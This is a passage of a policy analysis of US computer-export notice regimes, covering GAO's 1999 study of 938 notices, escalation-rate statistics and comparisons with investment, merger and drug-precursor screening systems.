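Giving several agencies a veto catches more risky sales but also holds up more harmless ones. Suppose each of five agencies has a 20 percent chance of recognising a risky buyer and wrongly objects to 1 percent of harmless ones. If the agencies judge independently, at least one will object to 67 percent of the risky sales (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 5 percent of the harmless ones (1 − 0.99⁵). Real agencies share intelligence and often miss the same buyers, so the benefit is smaller. The NAC regulation names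 only BIS as the body that answers the exporter and does not specify what happens if BIS and the Defense Department disagree. If BIS can overrule its partners, one overcautious agency is less likely to block a harmless sale, but BIS may also disregard a warning from the only agency that knows the buyer.

Neither procedure lets officials pause the review period while they question the exporter. BIS partly makes up for technical gaps by asking exporters to authorise it to contact the chip's designer, and says it will usually have the performance data already. Losing the chance to visit the buyer matters less, because BIS rarely makes such visits before export even without this deadline. It carried out 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal year 2025, compared with roughly 30,500 licence applications processed in calendar year 2025. Reviewers mainly lack the chance to send a short written question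 and wait for the reply. Japan's scheme for manufacturing know-how, described later, uses its 30 days for such an exchange with the company.

If officials can pause the review window to ask a question, an agency that is behind with its work can use a question to postpone the decision. Exporters would then lose the fixed deadline that makes a notice preferable to a licence. Allowing only one pause, of perhaps ten days, would prevent the worst delays and still give a reviewer time to resolve a simple doubt.

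Governments can avoid having to ask some questions during the review by including them on the form. In 1998, Commerce often had to ask about remote users after an objection. The January 2026 policy requires H200 licence applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, but the NAC rule doesn't require such a list in the notice. Requiring one for chips that customers may use over a network would give the exporter some extra work before filing but take no time out of the review window.

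### How much time reviewers have for each notice

The 938 computer notices came to roughly 70 a month. As an illustration, if one agency assigned two full-time reviewers to them, and each had 140 hours a month to read files, they could spend an average of four hours on each notice. If the volume rose tenfold, the same two reviewers would have 24 minutes per notice, which is enough to search for a name in a database but hardly enough to trace the owners of an unfamiliar trading company.

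Lengthening the window would not give reviewers more working time per notice. At the 1998 rate of about 2.3 notices a day, about 23 would be open at any time under a 10-day window and 57 under a 25-day one, but the reviewers would still have 280 hours a month for 70 new notices, or four hours each. A longer window helps when reviewers are waiting for outside replies or have an unusually busy week, but it cannot make up for a permanent shortage of staff.

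The default rule then determines what happens to the notices reviewers don't have time to check. Suppose a useful check takes two hours, so the two reviewers can handle 140 of the 700 notices each month. Where silence authorises the export, the other 560 go through unread. If one notice in ten deserved escalation and the reviewers chose which to read at random, they would miss 56 such sales a month. Where exporters must wait for confirmation, the 560 join a backlog. After three months, 1,680 notices would be waiting, which is a year's work for the same reviewers. Officials would be under heavy pressure to confirm notices without reading them. If they did, exporters would still face the delays of a licensing system, but their sales would get much less scrutiny.

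Reviewers short of time would start with the riskiest countries and with names already on their lists, which would catch many of the obvious cases. Front companies would benefit most from the shortage, because unfamiliar names take the longest to investigate and reviewers have the least reason to look into them. In 1998 an overloaded agency could also object to anything it had not managed to read. This would have prevented misses by passing the work to licensing officers, but it would also have raised the escalation rate even if the buyers were no riskier than before.

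Current staffing and caseload give some idea of how much extra work BIS could take on. GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but no long-term workforce plan. Recent funding increases went mainly to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of the technology supply chain. In 2025 BIS processed about 2,500 licence applications a month, taking an average of 62 days for each. Seventy notices a month would increase the number of cases by about 3%, and 700 would increase it by more than a quarter.

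A government that cannot hire more reviewers can reduce the number of notices. NAC does this by letting one notice cover repeated shipments, although its rule that each exporter must file separately adds notices. Raising the technical threshold, as the computer regime did in January 2000, is simpler and reduces the workload immediately, but officials are no longer notified of sales below the new threshold.

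## What happened to 938 computer export notices

The fullest public record of how officials used their ten days is a study GAO published on 24 September 1999. Floyd Spence and Ike Skelton, the two senior members of the House Armed Services Committee, asked for it. The study covers every notice in Commerce's export control database from 3 February 1998, when the procedure began, to 19 March 1999. GAO's auditors counted the outcomes, read the agencies' files on their objections and interviewed officials about their reasons.

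Of the 938 notices, the agencies released 828 and escalated 101. Commerce sent the other nine back as incomplete or wrongly filed. Commerce then handled the 101 escalated notices as licence applications, approving 16, denying six and returning 79 without action. All 16 approvals carried the same three conditions: the buyer needed Commerce's permission to pass the computer on, the buyer had to follow a security plan, and the exporter had to confirm delivery and installation.

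### How many sales the regime stopped

Anyone who wants to say how much the regime stopped can choose between three figures.

| What is counted | Notices | Share of 938 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 101 | 10.8% |
| Escalated, then denied or returned without action | 85 | 9.1% |
| Escalated, then formally denied | 6 | 0.6% |

The first figure includes the 16 sales that officials eventually allowed. The last leaves out the 79 returned applications, although returning an application also blocked the sale. The middle figure is the best of the three, but it is accurate only if none of the returned applications later led to a sale.

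GAO could not test that assumption because Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications. Commerce relied on its licensing officers' memories and on exporters to mention the earlier case. One licensing officer told GAO that exporters had resubmitted very few. If exporters had resubmitted 20 of the 79 and won approval, the share blocked would fall from 9.1 to 6.9 percent. If the officer remembered correctly, the share is closer to 9.1 percent.

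Some of those sales ended for reasons that may have had little to do with the objection. Exporters asked for their applications back when the customer cancelled the order, wanted a faster or slower machine, or changed the intended use. Others missed the 30-day limit. GAO doesn't say how many of the 79 ended for each reason.

Companies also often filed notices in anticipation of deals that did not close, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). He estimated that the number of computers shipped was between a quarter and a third of the number of notices. Some of the 79 returned applications were probably for deals that would have fallen through anyway.

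Commerce approved 16 percent of the escalated notices, compared with 36 percent of the exports that were filed as licence applications from the start. Of those 146 direct applications, it approved 53, denied nine and returned 84. Exporters who expected to need a licence had probably collected the documents beforehand, while those whose notices drew an objection had to find them within 30 days. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the direct applications also covered computers too fast for the notice procedure.

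### Where the escalations fell

GAO's country figures show that the average of 10.8 percent describes few destinations well.

| Destination | Notices | Escalated | Escalation rate | Approved | Denied | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 11.7% | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 10.5% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3.2% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 53.8% | 6 | 2 | 13 |
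| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 4 | 18.2% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 others | 185 | 4 | 2.2% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 10.8% | 16 | 6 | 79 |

China accounted for more than half of the notices, so its escalation rate largely determines the overall average. Of the 35 destinations, 26 had no escalations, including the United Arab Emirates, which had 29 notices.

Russia's low rate is surprising, since sales to Russian weapons laboratories were a major reason for the law. IBM was facing prosecution over its Russian sale, so companies may have applied directly for licences when they had doubts about a Russian buyer and used the notice procedure for safer ones. That would explain why exporters filed 31 direct licence applications for Russia, or one for every three notices, but only 37 for China, or one for every fourteen.

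India's rate has a different cause. GAO attributes the 21 objections to sales to India primarily to the sanctions President Clinton imposed on India and Pakistan on 18 June 1998, after both countries tested nuclear weapons in May. Agencies had also objected to some sales to India before June, when the buyers were research institutes or government bodies that might have passed the computers to missile or nuclear programmes. GAO does not separate the earlier objections from the later ones, so the exact effect of the sanctions is unknown.

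Excluding India entirely gives an upper estimate of that effect. For the remaining 899 notices, the escalation rate is 8.9 percent (80 notices), the share denied or returned falls to 7.8 percent (70), and the share formally denied falls to 0.4 percent (4). At the other destinations' escalation rate, India would have had three or four escalations instead of 21. Pakistan had no effect on the total because nobody filed a notice for a sale there.

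Officials approved six of the 21 escalated sales to India, or 29 percent, compared with 10 of the 80 to other countries, or 12.5 percent. This suggests that some objections to the Indian sales reflected policy towards India, and that officials found the buyers acceptable once they examined the cases. Licensing had become the usual route for India. GAO reported in November 1999 that 79 of the 113 computers approved for India since late 1997 had gone under a licence for machines in the notice range, compared with 48 of 1,924 for China.

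### Who objected, and to what

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 of the 101 notices, the Defense Department to 55, the State Department to 14 and the Commerce Department to three. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, objected to none.

These figures add up to 131, so at most 30 notices can have drawn more than one objection, and at least 71 drew exactly one. The other agencies may have agreed with a lone objection, since Commerce told GAO that an agency often kept quiet once another had objected. The figures also imply that between 29 and 46 of the escalations rested on the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency alone. That agency stopped being a separate reviewer on 31 March 1999, twelve days after GAO's count ended.

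Most objections cited possible military or weapons-related activity by the buyer. The largest identifiable group concerned Chinese telecommunications. Of the arms control agency's 59 objections, 39 were to sales to China, and 29 of those involved telecommunications buyers. Its officials told GAO that these buyers had close ties to the Chinese military, which could use the computers for command and control. The Defense Department had similar worries about several other Chinese civilian organizations.

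The 29 telecommunications cases and the 21 Indian ones make up half of all escalations, so two general judgements, one about an industry and one about a country, explain much of the escalation rate. Neither judgement was unreasonable, but an agency can object on such grounds while knowing less about the particular buyer than the phrase "suspect end user" implies. GAO does not report how many notices for Chinese telecommunications buyers the agencies released.

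The State Department objected to three sales on foreign policy and human rights grounds unrelated to weapons. Two were to Chinese public security bodies, and one would have passed through an intermediary in Serbia.

The six formal denials were based on more specific concerns about the buyers. GAO's examples are Chinese research institutes reportedly doing military or weapons-related work and Indian buyers involved in missile programmes.

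Commerce argued that agencies usually objected because they lacked information about the buyer. GAO rejected this in its November report, noting that most of the 101 objections cited military or weapons concerns. It added that only 16 of the applications had been approved, which did not fit Commerce's suggestion that the concerns disappeared once agencies had the information.

The approval figure is weaker evidence than GAO suggested. Officials decided only 22 cases, approving 16. In some of the 79 returned cases, the missing facts never arrived, so it is unknown what officials would have concluded from them. Exporters with the most doubtful customers also had the most reason to give up, so the 22 decided cases would tend to be the easier ones. GAO's first argument, which draws on the agencies' own files, is stronger, although an agency can have a real concern about a buyer because it knows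 too little.

### The nine buyers who already had American computers

GAO also checked whether the notices caught buyers whom exporters had previously treated as harmless. It compared the buyers in the 101 escalated notices with the recipients of computers that companies had shipped to tier 3 countries without a licence between January 1996 and September 1997. Nine of the escalated sales were to buyers who had received one of those computers. Four of the nine sales were for China, four for India and one for Israel.

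In the Chinese cases, the agencies feared that telecommunications and university buyers might divert the computers to military or weapons-related work. The Israeli buyer was a university with possible links to such work. All four Indian objections were based on the sanctions. Commerce eventually approved one of the nine sales and returned the other eight applications, but the buyers still had their earlier machines.

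Commerce replied that nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the exports that companies had made without a licence before the law, which implies about 345 earlier exports. It considered nine cases too few to be strong evidence for the new procedure. GAO agreed that the proportion was small but said the cases showed that the process "is working and has been successful in identifying suspect end-users".

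Both sides overstated what the number showed. The four Indian cases among the nine are not evidence of mistakes by the exporters of 1996 and 1997, because the sanctions did not exist when they shipped. The other five cases are about 1.4 percent of the earlier exports. But GAO's method could identify a buyer only if it ordered again and an agency objected, so Commerce's percentage did not measure how many early sales had gone to the wrong people. The method would have missed a weapons institute that bought one computer in 1996 and never ordered another.

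In the five cases, reviewers raised doubts about buyers to whom companies had been willing to sell on their own judgement. Congress had meant to correct this reliance on companies' judgement. GAO reports suspicions about these buyers but no confirmed military use, so the cases don't show that the doubts were justified.

### "More than 10 percent" before Congress

On 28 October 1999 the House Armed Services Committee met to consider the plan to raise the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS. Spence, who had co-written the notice law, opened by saying that the government had required a licence application in "more than 10 percent" of notices because of security concerns. He concluded that the process had helped keep American supercomputers from potentially dangerous users and that the government should continue to see where such machines were going.

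The percentage was accurate, but "security concerns" also covered the Indian sanctions cases and the State Department's human rights objections. Harold Johnson, presenting GAO's findings, gave the committee the counts and outcomes, including the 16 approvals.

Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, wrote in his testimony for the hearing, *Supercomputer Export Controls* (Milhollin, 1999), that the process had "worked brilliantly" and had blocked 85 sales. He named seven of the would-be buyers. Officials had denied sales to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, India's Space Applications Center and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he linked to Chinese missile production. Commerce had returned applications for sales to two other Indian institutes, Israel's Weizmann Institute and Rafael, an Israeli weapons developer.

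Milhollin also used the rate to forecast that at least 85 American computers would reach foreign nuclear and missile programmes during 2000 if the level rose to 6,500 MTOPS. If the level stayed the same and the number of notices doubled, he argued, an objection rate of ten percent would keep roughly 170 computers from such programmes and from military sites. He used the same ten percent to argue that the law hardly hurt the industry, since tier 3 countries made up only about five percent of the market and ten percent of that was half a percent of sales.

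His named cases are stronger evidence than his forecast. In the forecast, he counts every blocked notice as a computer that would otherwise have gone to a weapons programme, but the 85 blocked notices include cancelled orders, sales to Chinese telephone companies and Indian sales that drew objections because of the sanctions. He also assumes that the buyers in future notices would be as suspect as those of 1998.

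Reinsch's newer figures made the regime look much less productive. His prepared statement, *High Performance Computer Export Policy* (Reinsch, 1999), put the total at slightly more than 2,500 notices, of which 205, or 8 percent, had become licence applications. Officials had denied nine of the applications. Under questioning, he added that they had approved 28 and returned 139, which leaves 29 undecided. Later in the hearing, he gave the number of objections as 189 instead of 205 and did not explain the difference.

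He also described the nine denials as "less than one half of one percent" of the 205 applications, but they were 4.4 percent. The smaller figure is correct only as a share of all 2,500 notices.

Subtracting GAO's count from Reinsch's totals leaves about 1,560 notices and 104 escalations after 19 March 1999, an escalation rate of roughly 6.7 percent. Excluding the roughly 120 notices still pending raises the rate only to about 7.2 percent. Neither GAO nor Reinsch explained the fall in the rate. One possible cause is that the arms control agency, which had raised more objections than any other reviewer, no longer existed. Another is that faster chips were bringing more ordinary machines into the procedure. Reinsch said that notices had risen to hundreds a week since the beginning of September, and he worried that overloaded agencies would start rejecting them without review.

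Robin Hayes, a committee member, compared the 2,500 notices with the nine refusals. He suggested that officials were spending their time on sales they did not need to examine, and asked what the ratio ought to be. Reinsch called it a fair point and said his department had not asked itself that question. He added that the number of objections gave a different perspective, because many exporters never pursued a licence after an objection and the case "sort of vanishes into the ozone".

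Spence asked whether the nine denied sales would have gone ahead without the law. Reinsch thought not, because the exporters would probably have applied for licences on their own given who the buyers were. Under the notice requirement, he said, they did not have to make that decision, because they had to report the sale anyway and could let the government judge the customer. He acknowledged that companies had failed to apply in the Russian cases.

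Milhollin's list gives Reinsch some support. Several of the Indian buyers were on British government or State Department lists of bodies linked to weapons programmes, so an exporter could have recognised them. The sale to Rafael is harder to square with his account. Sun Microsystems had evidently filed a notice for it, because GAO's tables show no direct licence applications for Israel while the arms control agency, one of the two objectors, still existed. Sun may have left the judgement to the government, as Reinsch described, or it may have missed the obvious clue that Rafael's full name included the word "Armament".

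The other two witnesses argued mainly about which computers mattered. Dan Hoydysh spoke for the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), which wanted the 6,500 level to take effect immediately. He said the industry did not want to abolish the notice process, but that machines below that level were ordinary commercial products. Companies such as Apple sold through distributors and could not name the final buyer at the time of export, so they were forgoing sales to tier 3 countries. Those lost sales produced no notices, so the escalation rate covers only the sales that companies still thought worth reporting.

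Stephen Bryen, who had run the Defense Department's technology security office, agreed that controlling small machines was pointless and proposed exempting any with fewer than eight processors. But he opposed raising the MTOPS level until the government had studied how more powerful computers would affect China's weapons programmes. He also doubted that reviewers could usefully separate civilian from military buyers in China. He said Chinese supercomputers were networked, so a military institute could run its calculations on a machine in a toy factory.

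The increase took effect as planned despite the committee's use of the ten percent figure. Spence had conceded at the hearing that Congress would be out of session until about the January deadline and would probably have no chance to respond. After the increase, exporters no longer had to give notice of the computers that worried Milhollin, which made his forecast of 85 dangerous sales almost impossible to check.

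## What an escalation rate can and cannot show

At the October 1999 hearing, Floyd Spence took an escalation rate of more than 10 percent as a sign that the notice procedure worked. Robin Hayes suspected that officials were wasting their time because they had refused only nine of 2,500 notices. Neither figure could show whether the procedure worked, because an escalation rate depends both on how risky the buyers are and on how well officials identify the risky ones. A low rate can occur because the buyers are harmless or because reviewers miss the risky ones.

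### One rate and three unknowns

Suppose a notified transfer counts as risky if officials who knew all the facts would refuse to license it. Three quantities then determine the escalation rate, *e*:

- *p*, the share of notified transfers that are risky
- *s*, the detection rate, which is the share of risky transfers that officials escalate
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transfers that officials escalate

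Officials correctly escalate a share *ps* of all notices. Harmless transfers make up 1 − *p* of the total, and officials wrongly escalate a fraction *f* of them. The escalation rate is the sum:

*e* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If 100 of 1,000 notices describe risky transfers, reviewers who recognise 70 percent of the risky transfers and object to 4 percent of the harmless ones will escalate 70 + 36 = 106 notices, a rate of 10.6 percent.

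A published rate gives only the value of *e*, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Suppose the agencies in 1998 had picked 101 of the 938 notices at random without reading them. They would have escalated risky and harmless sales at the same rate, so *s*, *f* and the overall escalation rate would all have been 10.8 percent, whatever the share of risky buyers.

Finding out which escalations were justified gives the product *ps*, but not the share of notified sales that are risky (*p*) or the share of those that are escalated (*s*). Forty-two justified escalations could be about 90% of 47 risky sales or 10% of 420. To tell which, someone has to find out how many of the released notices were for risky sales, and officials normally have no reason to look at those notices again.

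The escalation rate is useful to someone who already has an estimate of how many sales were risky, perhaps from an intelligence agency. Officials cannot have caught more risky sales than the 101 they escalated, so if 300 of the 938 sales were risky, they missed at least 199. If only 20 were risky, at least 81 of the escalations were false alarms. The rate also gives exporters a fair idea of how often they will have to apply for a licence after all.

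### Two regimes with the same 101 escalations

Two invented cases show how much the escalation rate leaves undetermined. Both use GAO's totals of 938 notices and 101 escalations, and for simplicity both assume that the nine notices Commerce sent back were released.

| | Few risky buyers | Many risky buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky sales notified | 47 (5%) | 188 (20%) |
| Risky sales escalated | 42 | 75 |
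| Risky sales released | 5 | 113 |
| Harmless sales escalated | 59 | 26 |
| Harmless sales released | 832 | 724 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Escalation rate | 10.8% | 10.8% |

If few buyers are risky, the regime protects well. Doubling the intelligence staff could stop at most five more sales. The government would do better to reduce the 59 false alarms, for example by settling simple doubts faster or exempting customers it has already checked. It might also consider raising the technical threshold, since only about one buyer in twenty is risky.

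If there are many risky buyers, three out of five risky sales go through, and about one release in seven is a mistake. In that case, the government needs better intelligence on buyers, more time for each file, or a licence requirement for the kinds of customer that reviewers most often misjudge. False alarms are then a minor problem, and officials who believed they were in the safer situation and objected less often would make things worse.

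An auditor who read only the escalated files would favour the wrong regime. The share of objections that are justified is 42 percent (42 of 101) when few buyers are risky and 74 percent (75 of 101) when many are, but the second regime misses 113 risky sales. In 1999 GAO read the agencies' files on their objections, which could show whether the agencies had reasons for objecting but not how many similar buyers they had let through.

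The licensing outcomes of 1998 and 1999 fit both the case with few risky buyers and the case with many. Suppose all 16 approvals and all six denials were correct. In the first case, 43 of the 79 returned applications were for harmless sales, which is possible given how many customers cancelled or changed their orders. In the second, only ten were for harmless sales, which is possible if exporters with doubtful customers tended to give up.

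A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. After 19 March 1999, the escalation rate for computer notices fell to roughly 6.7 percent. Starting from the case with many risky buyers, the formula gives that rate if the share of risky sales fell from 20 to about 9 percent and the reviewers worked as before, or if the buyers stayed the same and the detection rate fell from 40 to about 19 percent. The government could welcome the first change but would have good reason to worry about the second.

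### Transfers outside the count

The formula covers only the transfers that exporters report. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 47 notified risky sales, and exporters or smugglers ship another 47 without notice. The escalation rate is still 10.8 percent, but officials have stopped only 42 of 94 risky sales, or 45 percent.

Governments that screen foreign investment publish some evidence on unreported deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, searches press reports, commercial databases, tips and classified reporting for deals that nobody filed. According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) gives the 2024 figures as 98 investigations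 and 76 inquiries. A government shutdown interrupted the committee's work for six weeks in autumn 2025, so the decline may not mean that fewer deals went unreported.

Britain has a similar record under its National Security and Investment Act of 2021, which obliges buyers to notify acquisitions in sensitive sectors and wait for approval. Companies that completed such a deal without approval can apply for it afterwards. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts 42 of these late applications in the year to March 2026, against 1,135 mandatory notices filed properly. That is about one late application for every 27 proper notices, but the number of deals that were completed without approval and never reported is unknown.

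These searches probably find a larger share of unreported deals than an export control agency could find of unreported sales. This is because a company's change of owner is usually recorded in a register or reported in the business press, while a mislabelled server shipped in a container may leave no record.

Some risky buyers stay away because they expect officials to recognise them. This deterrence protects the public, but it lowers the escalation rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prospective buyers are risky, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of risky sales and wrongly object to 2 percent of harmless ones. They escalate 98 notices, or 9.8 percent. Now suppose that 80 of the risky buyers hear about the reviews and give up. Equally accurate reviewers would then receive 920 notices and escalate 34, or 3.7 percent. The number of risky sales that go through would fall from 20 to four, but an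 observer who judged the regime by its escalation rate would conclude that it had become much less useful.

The same fall would occur if the 80 buyers had found a smuggler or a foreign supplier. American companies would then have lost the orders because of the regime, and whether it had kept the buyers from getting the computers would depend on how good the alternatives were. Telling deterrence from diversion requires evidence from outside the notice system, such as what the buyers ended up using.

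The escalation rate also depends on which sales exporters put through the notice procedure, so it can change even if the buyers, reviewers and intelligence stay the same. In 1998 and early 1999, companies filed 146 licence applications directly. If all of those sales had gone through the notice procedure and the agencies had objected to every one, the escalation rate would have been 22.8 percent (247 of 1,084) instead of 10.8 percent. That is an upper limit, because some of the computers were too fast to qualify for the notice procedure.

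### When officials change what they object to

Officials are more likely to be criticized for releasing a computer that turns up in a missile laboratory than for delaying a sale to a bank, so they may escalate even when they have no particular suspicion. In the case with many risky buyers, if nervous reviewers objected to another 100 notices, picked more or less at random from those they would have released, they would catch about 13 or 14 of the 113 risky sales they had been missing. The detection rate would rise from 40 to 47 percent, but false alarms would rise from 26 to about 112. The escalation rate would double to 21 percent, and a legislature that watched only that number might think vigilance had improved greatly.

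Pressure can also keep the escalation rate low. A Defense Department desk officer with a weak case might not have thought it worth taking to an Assistant Secretary. An agency that promises industry a low escalation rate can keep the promise by ignoring doubts.

A policy change can shift the rate suddenly. The American sanctions on India in June 1998 are the clearest example in the computer data, since India accounted for 21 of the 101 escalations. Officials needed no intelligence to recognise an Indian buyer, because the notice named the country. Suppose officials escalate 5 percent of notices, and a government then sanctions a country that accounts for 10 percent of them. If officials object to every sale there, the rate jumps to 14.5 percent, although they are no better at spotting a disguised weapons buyer.

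Sanctions change which transfers count as risky. If transfers to the sanctioned country's banks and hospitals now count as risky, *p* rises, and so does *s*, because these cases are easy to recognise. If the analyst keeps the old definition, the same objections count as false alarms and *f* rises. Either choice is defensible, but comparing rates from before and after the sanctions reveals little about the reviewers. An analyst can reduce this problem by reporting the affected country separately, as GAO's country figures allow for India.

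### Rates from four other systems

Officials in other fields also receive notices, release most of them and examine the rest more closely. Their escalation rates are not directly comparable with the 10.8 percent for computers, because officials in each system count different things.

Britain's investment regime has the most similar structure. Its mandatory notices cover 17 sensitive areas of the economy, and the UK Government says they are meant to ensure that it knows about the acquisitions it is most likely to want to examine. Officials who have concerns "call in" a deal for a full national security assessment. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports 1,324 notifications, up 15 percent on the year before. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and called in 54 of them, or 4.4 percent, according to the law firm Bristows. They also called in six deals that nobody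 had notified. A count of all call-in notices would add those six to the numerator, mixing the results of reviewing notifications with the results of searching for deals that were never notified.

The call-in rate does not show how often the government restricts or blocks deals. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) counts nine final orders, which impose conditions or block a deal, compared with 17 the year before. Only one of the nine blocked an acquisition outright. The call-in rate hardly changed between the two years (4.5 and 4.4 percent), while the number of final orders fell by nearly half. The government could therefore look equally vigilant or much more lenient, depending on which figure an observer uses.

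In the United States, a foreign investor can file a short declaration with CFIUS instead of a full notice. The committee then has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. In the last case, the parties may file a full notice if they want the certainty of a clearance. In 2025 the committee assessed 140 declarations. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 (26 percent), and could not reach a conclusion on 11. Counting those 11 as escalations too raises the rate to 34 percent.

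That rate varies widely from year to year. The committee asked for full notices in 18 percent of cases in 2021, 32 percent in 2022, 18 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024. The reviewers' skill is unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly. The mix of investors changed between 2024 and 2025, with declarations from Singapore rising from five to 13 and those from India from none to six. The committee was also short of staff in 2025, and a busy reviewer may ask for a full notice to gain time. The totals cannot show how much each of these explanations matters, and CFIUS cautions that many factors make trends in its data hard to extrapolate.

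Investors who expect difficulties often skip the declaration. Chinese investors appeared in only five declarations in 2025 but in 33 full notices, some of them repeat filings for the same deal. French investors appeared in 14 declarations and ten notices. The declaration rate therefore omits many of the deals that would worry the committee most. Of the 207 full notices, 114 (55 percent) went to a second-stage investigation. An investigation does not always indicate suspicion, because deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation automatically unless the committee finds that they do not harm national security.

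American merger review deals with competition, and the law selects deals mainly by size. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report large acquisitions and usually wait 30 days. If the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department wants to examine a deal more closely, it issues a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait until 30 days after both have supplied them. To stop a merger for good, the agency normally has to sue. In 1998, by contrast, the agencies reviewing computer exports could block a sale by objecting, which left the exporter to apply for a licence.

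According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The agencies could issue second requests in 1,944 of these and did so in 41, or 2.1 percent. They had already opened initial investigations in 9.7 percent of the 1,944, or 189 by the count in A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The escalation rate is close to that of the computer regime if initial investigations count as escalations, but only about a fifth as high if second requests do.

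The merger figures also show that an escalation rate can fall because more deals are reported. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the number of reported deals more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, and the rate of second requests fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent, even though the agencies issued more of them (roughly 65, compared with just under 50). The rate also fell between 2024 and 2025, from 3.0 to 2.1 percent, with almost the same number of deals. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) points out that the 2025 figures cover the last months of one administration and the first eight of another. The agencies' priorities may therefore have changed along with the deals.

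Governments also exchange notices about precursors, chemicals that traffickers can turn into drugs. Before a shipment of a controlled precursor leaves, the exporting country notifies the importing country's authorities through an online system, and those authorities can object. They are well placed to check whether the local buyer exists and has a use for the chemical. UN News (2026) reports that the system monitored over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. An escalation here would be an objection by the importing government, and the escalation rate would be the share of these shipments that drew an objection.

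The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which runs the system, lists a different statistic among its key facts, which is that governments have viewed 85 percent of the notices since the launch in 2006. Governments can't object to notices they haven't opened, so if the unopened notices are as risky as the others, the detection rate cannot exceed 85 percent, however capable the reviewers are. At the 2025 volume, about 5,100 notices a year would go unread. No other system in this comparison reports the share of notices viewed, although it is easy to collect and directly limits what the review can achieve.

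| System | Denominator | What an escalation means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports, 1998–99 | 938 notices | Exporter needs a licence | 10.8% |
| UK investment screening, 2025–26 | 1,220 notified acquisitions reviewed | Government opens a full assessment | 4.4% |
| US investment declarations, 2025 | 140 short declarations | Committee asks for a full notice | 26% |
| US merger review, fiscal 2025 | 1,944 eligible transactions | Agency demands documents and the wait continues | 2.1% |
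| Drug precursors, 2025 | Over 34,000 planned shipments | Importing government objects | No rate in INCB's key facts |

Escalation rates can differ even when reviewers are equally able, because the rate also depends on how many of the cases are risky. Suppose reviewers in two systems catch 80 percent of risky cases and wrongly escalate 2 percent of harmless ones. They will escalate about 25 percent of all cases if 30 percent are risky, but only 2.8 percent if 1 percent are risky. The American investment committee's higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is stricter than the merger agencies. A law that requires notice of every large merger brings in many harmless deals, so we would expect a low rate from a competent agency as well as from a careless one.

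Escalation also has more serious consequences in some systems than in others. Asking an investor for a longer form is a small burden, so a committee can reasonably do it on slight grounds. A second request can occupy lawyers for months, so agencies have reason to be sure before they issue one. An objection to a computer sale usually ended it. Officials who weigh these consequences sensibly will require different levels of suspicion before they escalate, so their rates will differ even if they face equally risky cases.

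### How to measure what reviewers miss

A government that wants to know its detection rate has to look for risky transfers among the notices it released. The most direct method is to pick some of those notices at random and give each the full investigation a licence application would receive, with no ten-day limit. The investigators should not know what the original reviewers decided, so it helps to mix in some escalated cases. Investigating those cases also shows how many of the original objections were justified, which the 79 returned applications of 1998 and 1999 left unclear.

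Checking a random sample of 50 of the 837 released notices would probably have distinguished the two invented regimes. With many risky buyers, officials could expect to find about seven mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. With few risky buyers, the chance of finding none would be about three in four. Commerce was then handling 247 licence applications for such computers, including escalated notices and direct filings, so 50 more reviews would have increased the work by about a fifth.

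Officials need to examine more files to measure a high detection rate precisely, because there are few mistakes to find. If they examined 200 released notices and found no risky sale, they could be 95 percent confident that the reviewers had missed no more than about 11 in total. With 42 confirmed catches, the detection rate would then be at least 79 percent (42 of 53). Officials can examine fewer files if they sample more heavily from the categories they worry about, such as trading companies with no history, and adjust the totals for the uneven sampling.

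The weakness of this method is that a full investigation can also miss risky sales. A front company that no intelligence service has noticed will pass both the quick review and the thorough one. If the investigators recognise only 70 percent of the risky sales the reviewers released, in the case with 113 misses they would estimate about 79 and put the detection rate at 49 percent instead of 40.

Planted test cases avoid that problem because the testers know which notices are risky. An inspector from outside the reviewing agencies would have cooperating exporters file notices for fictitious sales, some with warning signs that a good reviewer should catch. Airport security services run the same kind of test by sending inspectors through checkpoints with dummy weapons. If 30 of the planted notices were risky, reviewers who detect 89 percent would escalate about 27, and those who detect 40 percent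 would escalate about 12. The harmless planted notices would be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

Once officials know both rates, they can run the formula backwards and estimate the share of risky sales:

*p* = (*e* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

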